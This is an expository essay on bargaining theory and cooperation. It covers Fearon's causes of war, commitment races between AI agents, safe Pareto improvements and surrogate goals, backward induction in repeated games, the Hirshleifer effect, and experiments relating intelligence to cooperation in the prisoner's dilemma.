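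Fearon's example of a disagreement about strength is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. They disagreed partly because Japan knew more. It had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and also knew how far its own largely untested army had improved. Japan could not safely end the disagreement by sharing what it knew, because doing so could have spoiled its plans, and Russia would have had no reason to believe its claims about its army.

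More intelligence should prevent some wars. Fearon points out that analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated, and more capable analysts should disagree less often. But getting better at guessing what B is hiding can make war more or less likely. Suppose h is 0.25, so A makes the safe offer and there is no war. A then develops a way of estimating B's costs that is right 80 per cent of the time. When the estimate is "high", the chance that B's costs really are high rises to 57 per cent, so A offers 10. If B's costs are actually low, B rejects the offer and fights. War now happens 15 per cent of the time, although A's expected payoff has risen from 55 to 59.75. A perfect estimate would raise the payoff to 63.75 and prevent war.

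If h had started at 0.5, the same 80 per cent accuracy would have cut the chance of war from 50 to 10 per cent. Better insight can therefore increase or reduce the risk, depending on what A would have done without it. If A also became better at fighting, so that it lost only 2 by fighting a war, it would make the low offer whenever h was above one sixth. A may also find h harder to estimate if B has unfamiliar values, because A must guess how much B cares about the prize as well as how strong B is.

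*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) reports a mild version of this trade-off. In the experiment, 216 people, several language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents, which update probabilities as they receive evidence, played the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, although others often rejected these offers. A rejected trade is far less destructive than a war, but it too can waste a possible gain.

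### Promises that would prevent the war

Even with nothing to hide, agents may fight because they can't bind themselves to a settlement. Clifton gives the example of two countries that both claim a holy site they can't divide. They could toss a coin for it, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result peacefully unless something bound it to do so. Similarly, a country may attack a rival that is growing stronger if the rival can't promise not to exploit its strength later.

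Fearon treats indivisible prizes as a possible but not very convincing separate cause of war, because states can usually compensate each other or take turns. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, which fits the case of the holy site.

More capable agents may have better ways to make their promises credible, such as programs that read each other's code or a successor built to carry out a treaty. But they would still need to choose promises that are compatible.

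### Demands that add up to more than everything

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who demands 50 per cent of a resource, and Bob, who demands 70 per cent. If both have committed to fight rather than accept less, their commitments are incompatible and they will fight, even though both might have preferred a 60–40 split in either direction to fighting.

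Each agent's demand can be reasonable given what that agent believes about the other. Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a fight would leave each agent with 20 on average. Bob thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Alice will demand only 30, and a 30 per cent chance that she will demand 50. If he demands 70, he can expect 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55, which is more than the 50 he would get by demanding 50. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to demand 50 or 70. If she demands 50, she can expect 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 35, which is more than the 30 she would get by demanding 30. So they demand 120 between them and fight, which leaves each with 20 on average, even though both calculated correctly and neither hid anything about their strength.

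Very capable agents might still fight because each might do better by committing before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash. A driver who learns of the other's commitment before making one has a reason to swerve, so each may try to commit quickly and avoid learning anything that would give them such a reason.

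Agents can cause the same disaster while trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but have slightly different standards of fairness. Suppose they must divide 100 acres, and one wants as much land as possible while the other has no use for more than 50 acres. If neither gets anything without agreement, the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives them 50 acres each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is 66.7 acres for the first and 33.3 for the second. If each has adopted the standard that favours it, they demand 116.7 acres between them, and each punishes the other for what it sees as an unfair demand.

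Kokotajlo argues that even very intelligent agents might not foresee this in time. Agents as a group would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each can gain by committing before the others, so they may commit before using the intelligence that would have warned them. To the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among people, he replies that an AI system could bind itself permanently by changing its code, and might care less about its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is serious.

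The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent agent could resist such pressure by refusing to simulate the other side until it had committed. Within days, its author found a possibly fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

### Why stronger commitments may not help

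In DiGiovanni's 2026 model, agents can make fully credible promises and have no private information, so any fighting must have another cause. Before bargaining, each agent can bind itself to limits on how it will bargain, choose whether to learn about the other's commitments, or spend longer thinking and preparing. Bargaining begins once both know which program the other has committed to. The agents then either make compatible demands or do what they said they would do if bargaining failed.

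These programs can be more flexible than a fixed demand. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's will eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. In the model, agents can also commit in stages or at different times, and develop new abilities along the way.

Bob might try to avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before he chooses his own. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why this could leave him worse off. Alice can write her program to demand more if Bob looked, since he probably looked in order to adapt to what he found. Suppose it demands 70 if he looked, and Bob thinks it is equally likely to demand 50 or 70 if he didn't. He gets a safe 30 if he looks, but an expected 35 if he demands 50 without looking. He may therefore prefer not to look, even though he risks a fight.

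Bob could instead choose his program without looking at Alice's, but have it lower its demand if their demands clash. Alice can respond by having her program demand more of any program that backs down. She has the same worries about Bob, so both may be unwilling to use a program that backs down.

Alice and Bob also cannot rely on superrational cooperation to make their demands match. DiGiovanni points out that two agents can follow the same decision theory and still notice different evidence or simplify the problem differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* similarly argues that even arbitrarily capable agents may have different priors, the probabilities they start with before seeing any evidence. Fearon, following Harsanyi, argues instead that fully rational agents with the same information would give an event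 the same probability. If Fearon is right, sharing information would remove much of the uncertainty. If not, Alice and Bob could share everything they knew about the world and still expect different demands from each other.

This is why DiGiovanni does not assume that agents reach a Nash equilibrium. Alice and Bob can only respond to what they expect each other to do, which may be wrong, and each may gain by not finding out more. DiGiovanni argues that even capable agents may not learn to predict each other from past behaviour, because the past cases may have had much lower stakes and the agents may have changed how they reason since then. His argument shows that better promises are not enough to guarantee peace, but he doesn't claim that such clashes are inevitable or estimate how often they would happen.

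Clifton warns that better ways of making binding commitments could even make conflict worse by making threats more attractive. Suppose an agent gains 10 if its victim gives in to a threat and loses 5 if it has to carry the threat out. The threat is worth making if the victim gives in more than a third of the time. If more convincing commitments raise that chance from 30 to 50 per cent, an agent that made no threats before now has reason to make them, and must carry out half of them. If commitments were so convincing that every victim gave in, nobody would have to carry out a threat, but victims would still lose whatever they gave up.

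### Remedies that arrive too late

Clifton gives three reasons why capable agents may lack the means to disclose what they know and make binding promises, even if such means are possible. The first is competitive pressure early in the development of advanced AI. An agent might be able to design a more transparent successor, but fall dangerously behind its rivals while doing so. The rivals might all accept the delay if everyone else did, but they can't trust each other to keep that agreement until they have transparent successors.

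Early systems could also be able to start a destructive conflict before they develop abilities that could help them avoid one, such as inspecting each other's workings, redesigning themselves or anticipating how their commitments might clash.

The third reason could persist however capable the agents become. How willing a very complex civilisation is to fight may depend on so many details that others could find out only by running simulations of it that take a lot of computation. Others may also struggle to check whether the information it discloses is genuine. If an agent's inner workings become more complicated as it becomes more capable, checking could get harder even as other agents get better at analysing it.

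### Agents that prefer conflict

The cases so far assume that both sides want to avoid the cost of fighting, but a spiteful agent counts another's losses as gains. Suppose each state in Fearon's example values every dollar the other loses at 50 cents. Each will then hold out for at least $43.33 instead of $30, so the range of shares both accept shrinks from $30–70 to about $43–57. If each values the other's losses as highly as its own gains, both accept only an even split, and they are indifferent between that and war.

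Agents that refuse to settle for less than their favourite terms cause a similar problem. If two such agents want different terms, they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an agent would see no downside to conflict. But he expects milder preferences of this kind, including a taste for risk, to make the other causes of conflict more dangerous.

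Clifton suggests that training could produce spite by selecting agents that do better than their opponents. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make a rival lose 3, and training favours agents that score well compared with the average of the others. With one rival, the agent gains 2 points in the comparison. With three rivals, their average falls by only 1, so the agent breaks even, and with more than three it falls behind. If training keeps only the top scorer, attacking the leader could still help an agent in a larger group. Clifton also cites research on how evolution could favour spite (going back to Hamilton, 1970) and aggression towards outsiders (Choi and Bowles, 2007).

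An AI system might also acquire such preferences by learning from people. It could copy biases that lead people into fights they would, on reflection, rather have avoided. Greater intelligence might help it notice the bias, but wouldn't make it stop wanting its rivals to suffer if that was what it valued. Greater intelligence could even help it find easier ways to harm them.

### Making failure less costly

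Agents that can't be sure of agreeing can still try to make disagreement less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off than under their original way of bargaining, however that would have turned out. For example, Fearon's two states could make the same demands but agree that, if those demands clash, they will honour the result of a simulated war with the same odds as a real one. Each could then expect $50 instead of $30 after a failed negotiation.

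Agents don't have to agree on a fair division to make failed negotiations less harmful. But if failure is less harmful, each may be tempted to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2026) therefore expects an agent to accept such an arrangement only if doing so won't lead the other side to demand more. That condition might be met if each agent makes the same demands it would have made had the other refused to take part.

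A surrogate goal is another kind of safe Pareto improvement. Suppose an agent cares about a forest that a rival could threaten to burn. The agent might build a successor that also hates computer simulations of clouds, slightly more than it hates losing the forest. The rival would then do better to threaten to simulate clouds. The successor would concede as much to this threat as the agent would have conceded to save the forest. If the successor refused and the rival carried out the threat, the forest would survive. The rival would lose nothing unless it wanted to burn the forest for its own sake.

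DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask whether each agent would have reason to adopt such a change. They describe two AI assistants choosing a time for a meeting:

| | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both choose slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Both choose slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
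| **They choose different slots** | 0 | 0 |

Each assistant expects the other to demand its own favourite slot but give way to a program that always insists. Each therefore submits such a program, and no meeting takes place. They could instead submit renegotiation programs, which first work out what the original programs would do. If the result would be wasteful and both programs accept the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep the original result. For example, both might accept slot 3 whenever their choices would have clashed.

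The assistants could still insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, an agreed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. They prove that, under certain conditions, each player does at least as well by being willing to accept outcomes that give everyone at least their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. This minimum is 1 for each person in the meeting game. For Easton and Weston it would be 25 each, compared with the roughly 16 each could expect if both chose a square at random.

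The conditions include that the players can read and verify each other's programs, choose their own programs independently, and know each other's payoffs. The players must also prefer to include more options for renegotiation when this doesn't make them worse off. Most importantly, they must be certain that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate, for example by making higher demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the other side would have no reason to punish them, because the added outcomes leave both sides at least as well off and give the other side no gain beyond the guaranteed minimum.

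The guarantee can also be very weak. If Alice and Bob can divide their 100 in any way, the efficient outcomes include giving everything to one of them, so the lowest efficient payoff for each is 0. Each would get 20 even from a fight, so this theorem does not ensure that they avoid one, though they could still agree to replace the fight with a lottery. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players whose interests partly conflict may do no better than the guaranteed minimum.

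The Center on Long-Term Risk has other doubts about the result. Agents might respond only to whether others are willing to renegotiate at all, and demand more of those who are. The theorem also assumes that agents can verify how another program would have responded to programs it never meets. Surrogate goals may not need this, because others might only have to check that an agent's goals have changed. But surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

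The Center on Long-Term Risk expects capable AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks the systems or their developers could rule these out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. In April 2026 the organisation reported informally that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given a lot of explanation, though they could help with some conceptual tasks.

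## Can better reasoning or more knowledge destroy cooperation?

Foreseeing or knowing too much can make capable agents miss a gain, just as knowing too little about each other can make them fight. Suppose Bill and Rose play their exchange of caps 100 times, and both know in advance which round is the last. Each gets 200 points if both always give and 100 if both always keep. When there may always be another round, fear of punishment can sustain cooperation. A known last round removes that fear if both players reason perfectly.

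In round 100, there are no later rounds to affect, so each player gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does. Both can work this out in advance, so they know that nothing they do in round 99 will change what happens in round 100. That makes defection better in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction.

Cleverer strategies would not help, because no pair under which a player sometimes cooperates is a Nash equilibrium. With any such pair, there is a last round in which cooperation can happen, and after it both players defect and get 1 per round. The player who cooperates in that round could instead defect from then on, gaining a point at once and still getting at least 1 in every later round.

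The argument from the last round requires more than two clever players. To defect in round 98, Bill must expect Rose to defect in round 99, which depends on what she expects him to do in round 100. By round 1, the chain of beliefs about beliefs is about a hundred links long. The argument holds if the players' rationality and the length of the game are common knowledge, meaning that both players know these facts, both know that both know them, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

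### Players with limited memory

The game theorist Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that players can also cooperate if there is a limit on how complicated their strategies can be. He treats a strategy as a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state has a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Grim needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting forever.

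Suppose neither player can use more than 99 states, and both choose Grim. A player could do better only by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the 100th. But while the partner keeps cooperating, a machine that returns to an earlier state repeats the same loop forever, so it needs a new state for every round it counts, and this plan would take 100 states. With 99 states, the latest a player can first defect is round 99. That would earn 98 × 2 + 3 + 1 = 200, the same as cooperating throughout, so neither player gains by giving up Grim.

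Neyman's theorem also covers much larger machines. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, a later survey by Neyman, states the exact conditions. For any positive whole number k, if the game has enough rounds, T, and each player's limit is between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff per round is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. With k = 10, Bill and Rose would each average at least 1.9, even if their machines could have far more states than there are rounds. In this equilibrium the players choose their machines at random, and keeping up with an unpredictable partner can use up states that a machine could otherwise use to count the rounds.

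Cooperation disappears again when the limits on both machines' number of states grow exponentially with the number of rounds. A machine with a separate state for every possible history of its partner's moves could carry out any strategy. For 100 rounds, this takes 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 states, or about 10³⁰.

This takes little memory, because a record of the partner's 100 moves is only 100 bits, and a memory of 100 bits can be in 2¹⁰⁰ different states. The result therefore matters most for agents whose memory is short compared with the game. A language model that can reread every past round does not have this limit, which is a reason to test how the length of memory affects such models.

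*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to other two-player games, and requires only one of the two machines to stay below exponential size. Cooperation can therefore remain an equilibrium if Rose alone becomes much more capable, but not if both players do. Permanent defection is an equilibrium in every case, since a machine with only one state can play it.

### A little doubt about the other player

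People do not usually play as backward induction predicts. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues note that in many experiments both players cooperate for at least some time, and so do better than perfect reasoners would. They explain this without assuming any limit on memory or reasoning. Suppose Bill thinks there is a small chance δ that Rose can only play tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move), and that otherwise she calculates as he does.

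If a calculating Rose defects just after Bill has cooperated, she reveals that she isn't playing tit for tat. Backward induction then leaves them both with 1 point in each remaining round, so while many rounds remain she does better to imitate tit for tat. Bill also has reason to cooperate until she defects, because he risks losing only one point once, but gains a point in every round if she plays tit for tat. When δ is 5 per cent, he can expect to do better than under permanent defection if at least 20 rounds remain.

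Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on δ but not on the length of the game. In the exchange of caps, neither player defects while more than 8/δ + 3 rounds remain, provided they play an equilibrium that no other equilibrium would improve on for one player without hurting the other. If δ is 5 per cent and the game has 1,000 rounds, both players cooperate in at least the first 837. The limit is loose, because even if Bill were certain that Rose played tit for tat (δ = 1), it would allow defection in the last 11 rounds, though he should defect only in the last.

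If Bill became a better judge of character and δ fell to 1 per cent, the formula would rule out defection only while more than 803 rounds remained. But removing his doubt entirely may not end cooperation. Suppose he knows that Rose calculates, but she isn't sure that he knows. She still imitates tit for tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he gains too. They can both be well informed and still cooperate until near the end, as long as it is not common knowledge that she calculates.

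Doubt about the other player's values sustains cooperation less reliably. Suppose each player thinks the other might prefer cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting one. Kreps and colleagues find an equilibrium in which both then cooperate until the last few rounds, but also equilibria in which they don't. If only one player might have this preference, and both know that the other doesn't, they defect throughout.

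Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and report that it appears to predict play well. But in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) simulated strategies competing over many generations in games of fixed length, and exploiters eventually wiped out cooperation, although partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first.

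### News that arrives before a deal

Knowledge can also prevent a deal between groups that interact only once. Suppose two groups with different values each have an even chance of gaining control of 100 units of resources, and neither cares about anything the other would do with them. Each values x units at √x, so extra units matter less the more it has. Without a deal, each group's expected value is 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. If they agree beforehand to share equally, whoever wins, each is certain to get 50 units, worth √50, or about 7.07. But if they learn who has won before they agree, the winner refuses to share, because keeping all 100 units is worth 10 to it.

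Both groups would have paid to delay the news, although neither had misjudged its chances.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, although *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) credits Drèze with noticing it first. Insurance is a familiar example, since nobody can insure against something that is no longer uncertain. Hatchondo cites a survey of relatives of people with an inherited form of breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57 per cent declined a free genetic test. One reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance.

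A forecast can do some of the same damage. If both groups learn that one of them has a chance p of winning, that group can expect 10p from the gamble, so it will settle for no less than 100p² units. The other needs at least 100(1 − p)². This leaves

100 − 100p² − 100(1 − p)² = 200p(1 − p)

units to bargain over. The figure is 50 when p is 0.5, 18 when it is 0.9, and zero when it is 1. Better forecasters would therefore have less to gain from a deal if they made their forecasts before bargaining.

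The gain disappears if both groups value x units of resources at x. An equal split would then be worth 50 and the gamble 0.5 × 100 = 50, so they would lose nothing by learning the result first. If only one group had linear values, the two could still make a deal, which learning the result first would prevent. The linear group would accept any certain share above 50 units, and the other any share above 25. With a split of 60 to 40, the linear group gets 60 instead of 50, and the other gets √40, or about 6.3, instead of 5.

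An individual may want to learn something even if the group does not benefit. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) gives an example in which identical people expect a harvest of either 200 or 80 units of corn. Someone who secretly learns which it will be can trade at the old prices and raise their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everybody learns it, prices adjust, they all end up with their own harvest, and expected utility stays at 9.54. People would therefore spend effort trying to learn the size of the harvest before others do, without any gain to the group.

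Foreknowledge is useful to everyone if they can use it to change what they produce. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can invest a little corn in a crop that grows only in one kind of year, so public news helps everyone choose the right crop. For the two groups dividing 100 units, early news would be better than an equal split only if it let the winner turn the 100 units into more than 200. At 200, an even chance of winning is worth 0.5 × √200, or about 7.07, the same as the √50 each group gets from an equal split.

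Economists have found conditions under which each effect is stronger. Schlee (2001) proves in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* that better information makes everyone worse off if people share risks in competitive markets and their combined demand matches that of a single person who owns everything. In Hatchondo's model, people receive different private signals and disagree about what an asset will pay, which discourages them from sharing risk. More precise information reduces the disagreement and can leave them better off overall.

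### Knowing what the others will choose

Superrational cooperation depends on ignorance for a different reason. A player can infer much about the others' choices from her own only while she has no better evidence. Oesterheld imagines that someone in Hofstadter's letter game takes her reply to a post office, where a worker has become almost perfect at predicting what players write. He tells her that 18 of the other 19 will reply D. Her own choice is now almost no further evidence about theirs, so she gains about $5 by switching to D. She would also gain by switching if he had told her that all 19 would cooperate, because she would get $43 instead of $38.

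If every player hears such a prediction and defects, each gets $5 instead of $38. Each is right to use the information, given what the others do, but they would all have been better off without it.

Oesterheld's remedy is for players to commit before they learn anything. If all of them have resolved to reply C whatever the postal worker tells them, an accurate predictor can't announce that they will defect. Some decision theories build this in by requiring an agent to do whatever it would have committed to before it received the information, a feature Oesterheld calls updatelessness. An updateless agent still responds to evidence. For example, someone who bites into a foul apple throws it away, as she would have planned to do.

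The principle is more demanding in a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after tails. Resolving in advance to pay is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed tails, though, paying loses you $100 and gains you nothing. Oesterheld thinks you should pay, but grants that the arguments for paying are more complicated and less well established if you never considered committing to it beforehand.

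He applies the same idea to a compromise between different values. Two agents reason in exactly the same way, but the first values a slice of strawberry cake at 2 and a slice of vanilla at 1, and the second has the opposite tastes. Tomorrow each can press only one of two buttons on a machine that makes a single flavour, but they don't yet know which flavour. One button sends cake to the agent who presses it, and the other sends 20 per cent more cake to the other agent.

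Say the buttons send 10 and 12 slices, and the flavours are equally likely. If the agents agree today to give their values equal weight, all the cake will go to whoever likes the flavour more. Suppose instead that they wait until they know the machine makes vanilla. Equal weights would then leave the first agent with nothing, so a more natural compromise gives its values double weight. A slice of vanilla now counts the same whoever eats it, and each agent sends the larger amount to the other. The first agent's results are:

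| | Strawberry machine | Vanilla machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each sends cake to itself** | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| **They choose weights after learning the flavour** | 24 | 12 | 18 |
| **They keep the equal weights chosen beforehand** | 44 | 0 | 22 |

The second agent has the same averages. If the agents learn the flavour first, they lose more than half of what they could gain from cooperating. This happens because they value the flavours differently and can no longer trade a loss in one case for a larger gain in the other. Value is linear in cake here, so diminishing returns don't cause the loss, as they did for the groups sharing 100 units.

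Oesterheld doubts this would matter much for cooperation across a large universe. An agent would need broad, reliable knowledge of the decisions others face in distant places to change the weights considerably, and nobody has that. If a fact might shift the weights, he recommends persuading potential cooperators to become updateless before they learn it.

### Do intelligence and cooperation evolve together?

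The players in these models have fixed abilities, but McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, let ability evolve in simulated populations of 50 small neural networks. They measured a network's intelligence by its number of internal neurons, some of which stored a memory of earlier rounds. A network with no internal neurons repeated its first move in every round. Each network played a repeated game against every other, and those with higher payoffs, after a deduction for their neurons, left more offspring. The researchers ran ten 50,000-generation simulations of each of two games.

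The two games were the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck and each hopes the other will clear the road, but would rather shovel alone than stay there. In both games, evolution favoured larger networks most strongly around the times when cooperation rose above the level expected in a single round. These larger networks could respond to what a partner had done and so direct their cooperation towards other cooperators.

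Widespread cooperation could undermine itself, because networks that cooperated with everyone could then spread, and defectors could exploit them. Some of these defectors were complex networks that cooperated at first and defected later. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with more intelligent networks cooperated less on average (rank correlation −0.23). In the snowdrift game, intelligence and average cooperation were almost uncorrelated (0.009). In both games, cooperation levels varied more as intelligence increased, and the highest levels rose.

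The model gives some support to the idea that chances to cooperate favour the evolution of intelligence, but not to the idea that intelligence then raises cooperation. The lack of support for the second idea may be partly due to the model's design, because networks that respond to their partners make more random errors than networks that always do the same thing. All the networks compete for the same kind of payoff, so the model doesn't include agents with different values.

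*Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) suggests that the ability to work in groups is more likely to evolve first through conflict between groups, and only later to help with tasks such as coping with nature. If so, people's ability to cooperate within their own group may owe a good deal to conflict with other groups.

### When agents can bind themselves early

Backward induction no longer prevents cooperation if either Bill or Rose can make a binding promise before round 1. Suppose Bill visibly binds himself to play Grim for all 100 rounds. Rose's best response is to give her cap in the first 99 rounds and keep it in the last. She gets 201 points and he gets 198, instead of 100 each. Agents that can read each other's code might lose the useful doubt that Kreps and colleagues describe, but commitments like Bill's could sustain cooperation instead.

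Both groups dividing the 100 units have to be bound to share. If only one promises to share when it wins, it gets 50 units half the time and nothing otherwise. That is worth about 3.5 to it, less than the 5 it could expect if neither promised. Each group could make its promise conditional on the other's, but they would have to do this before either was likely to know the result.

Suppose there is a chance s that the second group has secretly found out who would win. It will refuse to share if it knows it will win and agree if it knows it will lose, so its agreement raises the first group's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/(2 − s). The first group turns down an equal split if that chance is above 0.707, which happens when s is above about 0.59. Suspicion that the other side knows more can therefore prevent a deal even if neither side has learned anything.

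Committing early can keep what agents learn later from destroying cooperation, but what they already know can still destroy it. The agents with the cake machine can accept equal weights because neither knows yet which flavour is coming. An agent who first considers equal weights after hearing "vanilla" has no reason to accept them except the argument for updatelessness. Easton and Weston have always known which square each prefers, so even if they commit early, they could commit to different squares.

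## Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

Perfect reasoners who know which round is the last will defect in every round, but most dealings have no announced end. In those cases, theory allows both lasting cooperation and lasting defection, and it doesn't predict which one more intelligent players will reach. Experimenters have therefore measured people's intelligence and watched them play.

Proto and colleagues published the largest such experiment in 2019. It had 792 participants, mostly students at the University of Warwick. On the first day they took the Raven test. Each of its 30 questions showed a grid of nine images with one missing, and participants had 30 seconds to choose which of eight candidates completed the pattern. In the main sessions two days later, people who had scored above the median played in one group and the rest in another. The researchers didn't tell participants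 how the groups were formed. When they later asked about 100 of them to guess, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

Each participant played a prisoner's dilemma by computer with an anonymous partner. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Everyone then got a new partner at random from the same group, and this usually went on for 45 minutes. The payoffs, with the first player's given first, were:

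| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| **First player defects** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

Each point was worth 0.4 pence, so a player who betrayed a cooperating partner gained less than a penny. If both players follow Grim, and so never forgive a defection, cooperation is an equilibrium when the chance δ of another round satisfies

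δ ≥ (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 2/25, or 8 per cent.

Bill and Rose needed a chance of 50 per cent because they had more to gain from a betrayal, relative to what they would lose afterwards. The 75 per cent in the experiment also exceeds the roughly 39 per cent that Dal Bó and Fréchette's stricter test requires with these payoffs.

In this version of the experiment, 66 people played in high-scoring sessions and 64 in low-scoring ones. The two groups cooperated about equally often for the first 20 rounds or so. The high scorers then learned to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while the low scorers stayed at about 40 per cent. Afterwards, the two groups were equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, which counts against the idea that the high scorers cooperated more because they were kinder.

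The groups were similar in personality, age and background, though people who differ in test scores may also differ in ways nobody measured. The experiment had only four sessions of each kind, and players in a session learn from one another, so the 130 players' results are not independent. But Proto and colleagues found a similar pattern in each pair of sessions.

They then repeated the experiment with 110 other people and cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent. Cooperation could still be an equilibrium and still passed the stricter test, but both groups mostly defected, except in one of the four high-scoring sessions, where cooperation rose. Among the high scorers, always defecting earned about 30.0 points a round and cooperating conditionally about 30.2, so defectors lost almost nothing. High scorers cooperated more when doing so clearly earned more, but not in all circumstances.

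### Slips and bad strategies

Proto and colleagues compare the low scorers' trouble in carrying out their own strategies to "goal neglect", which the neuroscientist John Duncan and colleagues studied with a reading task. People saw pairs of letters and numbers and had to read out any letter on the right. When a minus sign appeared, they had to switch to the left. Some people failed to switch even though they could state the rule, and this was more common among those with lower test scores.

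In the prisoner's dilemma, the comparable mistake is to defect just after both players have cooperated. A player who does this gains 2 points immediately but usually loses more later. Players did this about 2.5 per cent of the time overall, but low scorers did it more often.

Small differences in how often players slip can add up. Suppose two players have just cooperated and have three more rounds to play. If each slips 1 per cent of the time, their cooperation has a 6 per cent chance of breaking down before the end. If each slips 5 per cent of the time, the chance is 26 per cent. Players whose partners slipped may then be more suspicious of their next partners. High scorers were at least as likely as low scorers to answer defection with defection, so they didn't keep cooperation going by being more forgiving.

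Slips are only part of the explanation, however. Proto and colleagues also estimated which strategies people were using in their last five games:

| | High-scoring groups | Low-scoring groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 9% | 3% |
| **Always defect** | 4% | 44% |
| **Cooperate depending on the partner's moves** | 87% | 53% |
| **Expected points per round** | 46.3 | 33.0 |

In the low-scoring groups, always defecting earned 29.0 points a round, while a conditional strategy such as tit for tat would have earned 36.4, even with so many partners defecting. Players who defected in every round had therefore chosen a worse strategy, rather than forgotten to keep cooperating. They may not have known it was worse, because each player saw only their own games and couldn't observe how common each strategy was.

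High scorers also made decisions faster, so they played more games in the same time and had more chances to learn. When the researchers compared the groups after similar numbers of rounds, 21 per cent of high scorers and 43 per cent of low scorers were always defecting, so experience explains only part of the gap.

The personality results help separate the effect of understanding from that of goodwill. In other sessions, the researchers sorted 114 people by agreeableness, a trait that includes trust and altruism. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but most of this lead disappeared as they played. More conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because cautious people didn't want to risk cooperating alone.

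Intelligence made little difference at first and a large difference later, the opposite of agreeableness. The first version of the study, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2015), found that intelligence was the only trait that predicted people's opening choices. The later version, which had many more sessions, found a clear effect of agreeableness on those choices and no effect of intelligence.

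### When players prefer different outcomes

Proto and colleagues came up with the goal-neglect explanation after seeing how people played the prisoner's dilemma, so that game can't provide an independent test of it. They tested it with three other games, two of which are more directly relevant to players who prefer different outcomes. In all three games, each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another.

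One was the battle of the sexes, with the payoffs of Easton and Weston. The high- and low-scoring groups met about equally often and earned about the same on average. But the high scorers took turns more often, by more than 10 percentage points, while the low scorers were more likely to return to the same square.

Whenever the players meet, one gets 48 points and the other 25, so the total is 73 whoever gets the larger share. Taking turns therefore divides the total more evenly without increasing it. If the players always use Easton's square, Easton can expect to finish 92 points ahead. If they take turns, starting with Easton's square, this expected lead falls to about 13 points. Some lead remains because the game may stop before Weston's next turn. In the experiment closest to a conflict over which outcome to choose, intelligence was associated with a fairer division of the gains but not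 with a larger total.

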